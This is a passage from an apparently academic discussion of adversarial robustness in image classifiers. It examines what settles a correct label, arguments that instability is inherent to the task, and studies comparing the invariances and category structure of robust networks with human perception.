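
A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman underlies this question. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word he defined to mean green before some future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet nobody expects emeralds to be blue after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out properties useful for prediction. Buckner points out that this gives some reason to trust human categories but does not show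 that other categories would predict less well.

He suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features: find out which design choices produce which patterns, check whether a pattern appears under very different methods, and test whether changing the pattern has the expected effects. The existing evidence on the second test is mixed. Transfer between network designs suggests that the patterns are in the photographs, but poor transfer between training methods suggests that they depend on the method.

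The third test is hard to apply to photographs. Adding a frog pattern to a picture of a dog does not change the dog, but painting frog legs on the picture would not change the dog either, even though legs are a real feature of frogs. The test works better in Buckner's example of protein folding, where a network might find a complex pattern in a chain of amino acids that no chemist can interpret. If researchers could use the pattern to make a protein fold as they intend, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real.

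### What settles the correct label

Philosophical accounts of robustness distinguish a stable answer from a correct one. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on a modifier. Here the target is the label, the modifier is the picture and the intervention is the perturbation. A stable label can still be wrong, so we also need a standard for when it should stay the same.

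Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, connects robustness with knowledge as well as reliability. A network may label most photographs correctly and still rely on a pattern that a slight change would reverse. Its correct labels are then a weaker basis for knowing what a photograph shows than its accuracy suggests.

The standard for a correct label depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect, as four cases show.

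| Picture | What settles the class | Status of the human label | Does faint added noise alter the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | How people classify pictures | The truth, if careful viewers agree | No |
| Medical scan | A biopsy | Evidence | No |
| Photograph of a bird | Experts or DNA | Evidence from an expert, often neither truth nor evidence from a layperson | No |
| Cat and dog together, labelled "cat" | How people classify pictures | True but incomplete | No |

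The label "cat" means what people use it to mean when they label pictures. If careful viewers agree that a photograph shows a cat, no hidden texture could reveal that it really shows a frog. At best, the texture helps predict what people would say, and here they have already said it. A network that switches its label to "frog" is therefore wrong, even if the texture is informative in other photographs.

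Suppose a classifier has to detect a tumour, and a biopsy later settles whether there was one. A doctor's reading of the scan is then only evidence, and a pattern that no doctor can see may be evidence too. If two patients' scans look the same to doctors but the classifier gives them different labels, it may be right about both. If the doctors' readings were used as the correct labels, this difference would count as a robustness error even if the biopsies confirmed both of the classifier's labels.

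If the second scan is an edited copy of the first, the biopsy result applies to both, because the edit did not change the patient's tissue. A classifier that labels the two files differently is therefore wrong about one of them, whether or not doctors can see the edit. When the scans come from two patients, their similarity doesn't prove that the tissue is the same.

A classifier's answer can be wrong but still reasonable given the evidence in the image. Suppose half of all scans come from patients with a tumour, and a faint pattern appears in 80% of those scans and in 10% of the others. Finding the pattern raises the probability of a tumour from 50% to 89%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 18%. If an attacker erases the pattern from a scan of a tumour, a perfect statistician who knew only about this pattern would also answer "no tumour".

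Whether a classifier should use a pattern that people ignore depends partly on where it will be used. The pattern may improve diagnosis in a hospital that always uses the same scanner and protects its files from tampering. But even without an attacker, a new scanner or stronger image compression could erase the pattern, and the classifier would then miss tumours that doctors can see.

For the bird, as for the terrier breeds, an expert's label counts for more than a layperson's, but here a DNA test can show that the expert is wrong. A classifier could legitimately use the colours that birds see and people don't, though an ordinary camera, built for human vision, may not record them.

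With larger edits, a tester has to decide whether the label describes the photographed bird or what the picture shows. If someone repaints the bars on the bird's wings to match another species, an expert will name the other species, even though the bird's DNA hasn't changed. Faint noise changes neither the DNA nor the visible markings, so a classifier that changes its label when the noise is added is wrong at least once by either standard.

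If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, "cat" and "dog" are both correct labels. A classifier that answers "cat" for the original and "dog" for a perturbed copy has made no mistake. The proof that one of two different labels must be wrong assumes that each picture has exactly one correct label. A benchmark that stores only "cat" would count "dog" as an error. A switch to "frog" would still be a real error.

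### Does the task itself cause instability?

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, also discuss a picture of a cat and a dog, and argue that incomplete labels make classifiers less stable. If the training label is only "cat", ordinary training penalises the network for giving "dog" a high probability, even though the picture contains one. They recommend choosing the full list of labels first, then marking every class that appears in each picture.

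Turnbull and Čevora did not test this idea by comparing networks trained with complete and incomplete labels. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares gives it some support, because fitting wrong labels made a network fragile, but those labels were false, not merely incomplete. Missing labels also do not readily explain one of Turnbull and Čevora's own examples, in which faint noise turns a pig into an "airliner", because the picture contained no airliner for a labeller to overlook.

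They also argue more generally that every classifier, human or machine, has to change its label somewhere between two nearly identical pictures. They note that critics of computer vision implicitly want classifiers to be unstable exactly where people are. But the argument proves only that unstable pictures exist somewhere, not why a boundary between "pig" and "airliner" should run right next to a clear photograph of a pig.

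Turnbull and Čevora add that shifting, rotating or mirroring a picture usually doesn't change its class, so each unstable picture has many unstable copies. They calculate that the number of copies grows roughly with the square of the number of pixel values, while the volume of a small ball around each one shrinks much faster. The unstable share of all possible pictures should therefore approach zero as resolution increases, and they recommend higher resolution as a defence.

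Like Dai and Gifford's theorem, that calculation counts every possible picture equally, so we can learn little about photographs from it. Higher resolution could even help an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel value slightly, because there are more values to change.

Their last argument is about the difference between an object and its image. A photograph leaves out the object's true size and much of its surroundings, so very different things can look alike. One of their examples is a real assault rifle that someone had disguised as a toy. Most people would probably label the photograph "toy", which may be a correct description of what the picture appears to show but is wrong for a system meant to find weapons. A classifier that answered "rifle" because it picked up a detail people miss would be right.

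## Whether robust classifiers categorise as people do

A classifier with no robustness errors would keep its label through every small change that people ignore. It could still sort pictures differently from people, for example by swapping the labels for cats and dogs. Adversarial training requires the label to stay the same only for images close to a training photograph. Several early studies nevertheless suggested that networks trained this way come to resemble human vision.

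### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Just before its final scores, a network turns a picture x into a list of internal values g(x), its *representation*. Two pictures with the same representation get the same label, however different they look. To find such a pair, researchers take a photograph x, start from random pixels x′ and use gradient descent to reduce

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

until it is close to zero. If the network ignores the same things as people, x′ should then look like x.

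In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues showed such pictures to people in two tests. In the first, people said whether x′ looked more like the photograph or the random pixels it started from. In the second, they matched x′ to one of three photographs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

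| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Looks more like the photograph | Matched to the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 52.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 51.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 48.4% | 38.8% | 55.4% |

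Adversarial training made a large difference for ResNet50. But VGG16 is nearly as robust as DenseNet121, and people linked its pictures to the right photograph far less often. So a network's resistance to small changes does not determine which large changes it ignores. The first test is also lenient, since x′ only has to look more like the photograph than pure noise does.

Many pictures share a representation, and the search finds only one. Nanda and colleagues also ran the search while pushing x′ away from the photograph x, as measured by LPIPS. For the adversarially trained networks, between 0.3% and 14% of the pictures stayed closer to the photograph than to the noise. They also used LPIPS to judge which was closer, so the low figures partly follow from the design.

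If two networks both ignored exactly what people ignore, they would ignore the same things as each other. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) measured how far networks ignore the same things, without using human participants. The researchers made pictures that one network represents like the originals, then scored from 0 to 1 how similarly a second network represents the two sets. Two ordinary ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored about 0.6, and two adversarially trained ones scored about 0.93. But networks trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, scored only around 0.5 when compared with networks trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES, another variant, although all were similarly robust. Similarly robust networks can therefore ignore different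 things, and when they do, at most one of them can match people.

In vision science, *metamers* are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to a system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied metamers of neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Reznik and colleagues report that how well people recognised one model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognised them. The differences a model wrongly ignores are therefore often peculiar to that model, and a test that uses only pictures made with other models may miss them.

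### Attacks on the features people use

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) instead compared where an attack changes a photograph with the parts that people had marked as important for recognising the object, such as a monkey's face. They computed the rank correlation between each map of these parts and the attack's changes. If an attack has to distort the face to fool the network, people will probably notice, and it may mislead them too.

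Among 283 networks, more accurate ones withstood larger changes (correlation 0.70), but the attacks that fooled them were less concentrated on the marked parts (−0.53). Adversarially trained networks withstood large changes and had moderate scores on the second measure, though attacks on them still altered the background at least as much as the object. The best scores came from networks that Linsley and colleagues had trained to rely on the marked parts, which is unsurprising because they used the same kind of map for training and scoring. They also ran each attack for only three steps, so they may have overestimated how large a change each network can withstand.

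A broader comparison by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found little connection between robustness and average similarity to people. It compared the robust accuracy of 144 networks with their scores on 105 benchmarks covering human behaviour, brain recordings and accuracy on difficult pictures. The average behavioural score explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at a radius of 0.25/255 and practically none at 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet radius. Some individual benchmarks, especially those concerning texture, predicted robustness much better, but with 105 benchmarks, a few would appear to predict it well by chance.

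### Pictures on which robust models disagree

None of these studies directly compares how robust models and people label the same difficult pictures. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced a way to do this with *controversial stimuli*, which are pictures designed so that two models label them differently. A person's answer then shows which model is closer to human judgement. Using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they found that people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network over an ordinary one. When both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the pictures.

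Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable pictures by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a program that generates fairly natural-looking images. They took four robust ImageNet models (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and, for each pair, assigned class A to one model and class B to the other. An evolutionary search then adjusted BigGAN's 128 noise values and the weights of the two classes to minimise

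−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two models give. The sum is close to zero only if the first model is almost certain of A and the second of B. The search needs no gradients, so it works even if a defence hides them.

The eight classes were animals and vehicles, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck, and they formed 56 ordered pairs. The researchers combined each class pair with each of six pairs of models. They ran the search at least eight times per combination and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, which gave 1,008 pictures in total.

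Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, and every picture received ten answers. Participants had no time limit, chose between A and B, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often models and other people matched a participant's choice.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures made with it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
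| Each of the four models, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, all pictures | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One participant with another, all pictures | 81.3% |

### Why 50% was unavoidable

Simple arithmetic explains most of the first row, which looks like the most damaging result. On every picture, one model answers A and the other B, so any human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The two agreement rates must therefore add up to 100%. The four figures behind the first row are 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, which average exactly 50%.

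The arithmetic fixes only the average, so one model could have come out well ahead of the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one of the four models about as inconsistently as real people make choices. That model matched the simulated participants' choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. With real participants, the most uneven split between paired models was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed reliably from an even one. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four models is much closer to people than the others on these pictures.

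Testing models only on pictures where they disagree with each other doesn't show how far they all are from people. If two models each agree with people on 99% of pictures and make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree with each other on 2% of pictures, and each agrees with people on half of those. Two models that each made mistakes on a different 20% of pictures would also score 50% where they disagree.

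The same arithmetic applies to any subset of the pictures. The models agreed with people on 45.3% to 54.5% of the pictures that all ten participants labelled alike, and on 48.0% to 52.6% of those where participants said they were certain. These results make it unlikely that ambiguous pictures masked a model that agreed with people clearly more often than the others did, but they are not additional evidence of a mismatch.

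A score that also counts confidence need not cancel out in this way, because one model may have a wider margin when it is right than its opponent has when it is wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, this score was 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L and 0.10 for ResNet-101, and was not reliably different from zero for the other two models. So ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101 correspond weakly with people even on pictures that the search aimed at these models.

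The stronger evidence comes from the 17 models that played no part in making or selecting the pictures, because nothing forces their agreement with people towards 50%. All 17 did better than chance, but on average they matched a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The models also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share one non-human way of sorting the pictures.

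Within this group, the more robust models were not reliably closer to people. But with only 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest one.

### What the selection of pictures leaves open

Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures because robust models disagreed about them. The 17 other models learned from similar data, and several have similar designs, so they probably share some of the mistakes the search exposed. Nobody searched for pictures that would divide people. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that each biological visual system may have its own weak spots, which would be hard to find because researchers cannot easily optimise a picture against one viewer. If they could, agreement between people would presumably fall as well. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these pictures and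 does not measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

Participants also could not answer "neither". The experiments with omelettes and trucks showed that people can lean towards one of two labels without believing that either is right. Some of the generated pictures show clear objects, but others are hard to describe. The lack of a "neither" option matters less for the answers that participants called certain, which matched the majority answer of the other participants about 93% of the time.

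All 21 models are robust, so the experiment cannot show whether robust training moved them towards or away from human categories. The 2020 result on small pictures suggests that it moves models closer. Adversarial training could well make models categorise more like people and still leave the gap seen in the 17 models.

None of these disagreements is a robustness error, because the test does not compare pairs of nearby pictures. The 1,008 pictures need not be close to any photograph, and robust training does not restrict how a model classifies them. The four models used in the search also make many robustness errors. A network that made none might classify these pictures more as people do, but the definition of a robustness error does not guarantee this.

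### The set of images that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues approach the question by estimating the shape of a whole category. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for class c as the set of all images that it confidently puts in that class:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here p is the network's probability for the class and D is the number of values in a picture, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The set includes far more than photographs, and nobody can list its members, so the researchers sampled it with a procedure much like a targeted PGD attack. The procedure starts from uniform random noise and stops when the probability of class c exceeds 0.9. It uses no norm ball and only requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

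To count the directions in which the samples vary, Salvatore and colleagues used the *participation ratio*. It starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along perpendicular directions, which a standard calculation chooses so that the variations along them are uncorrelated. The ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For pictures of three pixels, it gives these results:

| Variances | Calculation | Participation ratio |
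|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3² / 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2² / 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2² / 1.02 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1² / 1 | 1 |

The pictures in the third row vary in all three directions, but the ratio is below 2 because most of the variation is along one direction.

This ratio gave the figures of about 3,060 directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 10 for photographs of a class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

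Most of the samples look like noise. The recognisable ones come from robust networks and from the classes with the lowest ratios. For instance, a network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios of at least 1,397 and produced no recognisable samples. The researchers judged this themselves and did not ask participants to label the samples.

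### Photographs of cats and images that people call cats

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially" misaligned. A set's volume typically grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a network with a 3,060-dimensional category should accept vastly more images as cats than people do. But the figure of 10 dimensions describes photographs of cats, and people also recognise cats in other images, such as grainy, tinted and badly compressed pictures.

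Benchmarks assume that people keep the label "cat" under every change within a norm ball. If this is true, the human category contains the entire ball around each clear photograph of a cat, and that ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The human category would then have as many dimensions as any network's, so counting dimensions could not show that the network's category is larger.

Adding these balls barely changes the participation ratio. Suppose each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs of cats, so the total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192, and suppose the ratio is 10. Adding random noise, spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255, to every pixel value increases the variance by about 0.0003 in every direction, or 1 in total, and raises the ratio only to about 10.1. The ratio stays low because most of the variation still lies along a few directions, even though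 the set now extends in all of them.

This calculation also partly supports the researchers. Even if people could recognise cats through noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, as large as the variation among the photographs, the ratio would be only about 40. Tolerance of noise alone cannot bring the human figure near 3,060. A set's volume depends on its width in each direction as well as on the number of directions, so an ordinary network's category may well be far larger than the human one. The noisy samples also suggest this, without any count of dimensions, because the network is over 90% confident that they show a cat and people see nothing in them. But these pictures have no human class, so they cannot form robustness errors.

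The comparison is also uneven because people collected the photographs, while the network's samples start as noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a small change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, the samples remain mostly noise and their ratio stays close to 3,072. To test people the same way, an experimenter would have to start from noise and alter it until a viewer saw a cat.

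The 90% confidence threshold also excludes many real photographs of the class, because robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on test pictures that they label correctly. The mismatch is greater for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. Salvatore and colleagues required a score of 0.6, but photographs typically score about 0.3 for a short description. CLIP's ratio was over 135,000, and a string of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom". A high ratio therefore seems to reveal little about any particular category, at least for CLIP.

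### What the correlation shows about cause

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the high dimension of a network's categories causes its adversarial examples, and that no network can become fully robust until its categories have about as few dimensions as human ones. The correlation across 18 networks fits this account, but it would also appear if robustness lowered the dimension. Adversarial training penalises a network for labelling any point in the ball around a photograph of a dog as "cat", which may shrink the region that the network labels "cat" and so lower its dimension.

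Differences in confidence could also produce the correlation. Because robust networks are generally less confident, the search may have to change the noise much more before they reach 90% confidence, which would leave the samples more alike and lower the ratio. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on real photographs would show how much of the correlation remains.

A second prediction was that the distance from a random picture to the network's category grows as the dimension falls. The measurements agree, with squared distances ranging from almost 0 to about 600. Again, this partly follows from the sampling, because samples that have moved only slightly from the noise keep most of its variation. But the researchers also started the search from photographs of other classes and found similar, slightly shorter distances. This result is better evidence because an attacker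 also starts from a photograph.

The theoretical argument supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It treats a category as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position among all possible pictures. For a random picture, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is an average radius of the ellipsoid. The first term shrinks as d grows, because the picture can differ from the ellipsoid in fewer directions outside it. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for few dimensions to about 50 for the full number. But a perturbation within the usual radius of 8/255 has a squared l2 size of at most 3. An ellipsoid at a squared distance of 50 would be out of reach, so real networks must have categories that come much closer to photographs than this model predicts.

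A category can also have the full number of dimensions without making a classifier fragile. In Nakkiran's toy problem with black and white squares, a classifier that goes by average brightness is robust, although each of its two classes fills half the space of possible pictures. It is robust because the squares lie far from the boundary between the classes. Robustness depends on that distance, and the number of dimensions is at best a rough guide to it.

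None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of its categories. Salvatore and colleagues mention this to show that such training did not produce the correlation, but it also means that nobody has changed only the dimension. They suggest that new training methods could reduce it. If a network trained this way, without attacked pictures, became more robust, that would be much stronger evidence for their account than the correlation.
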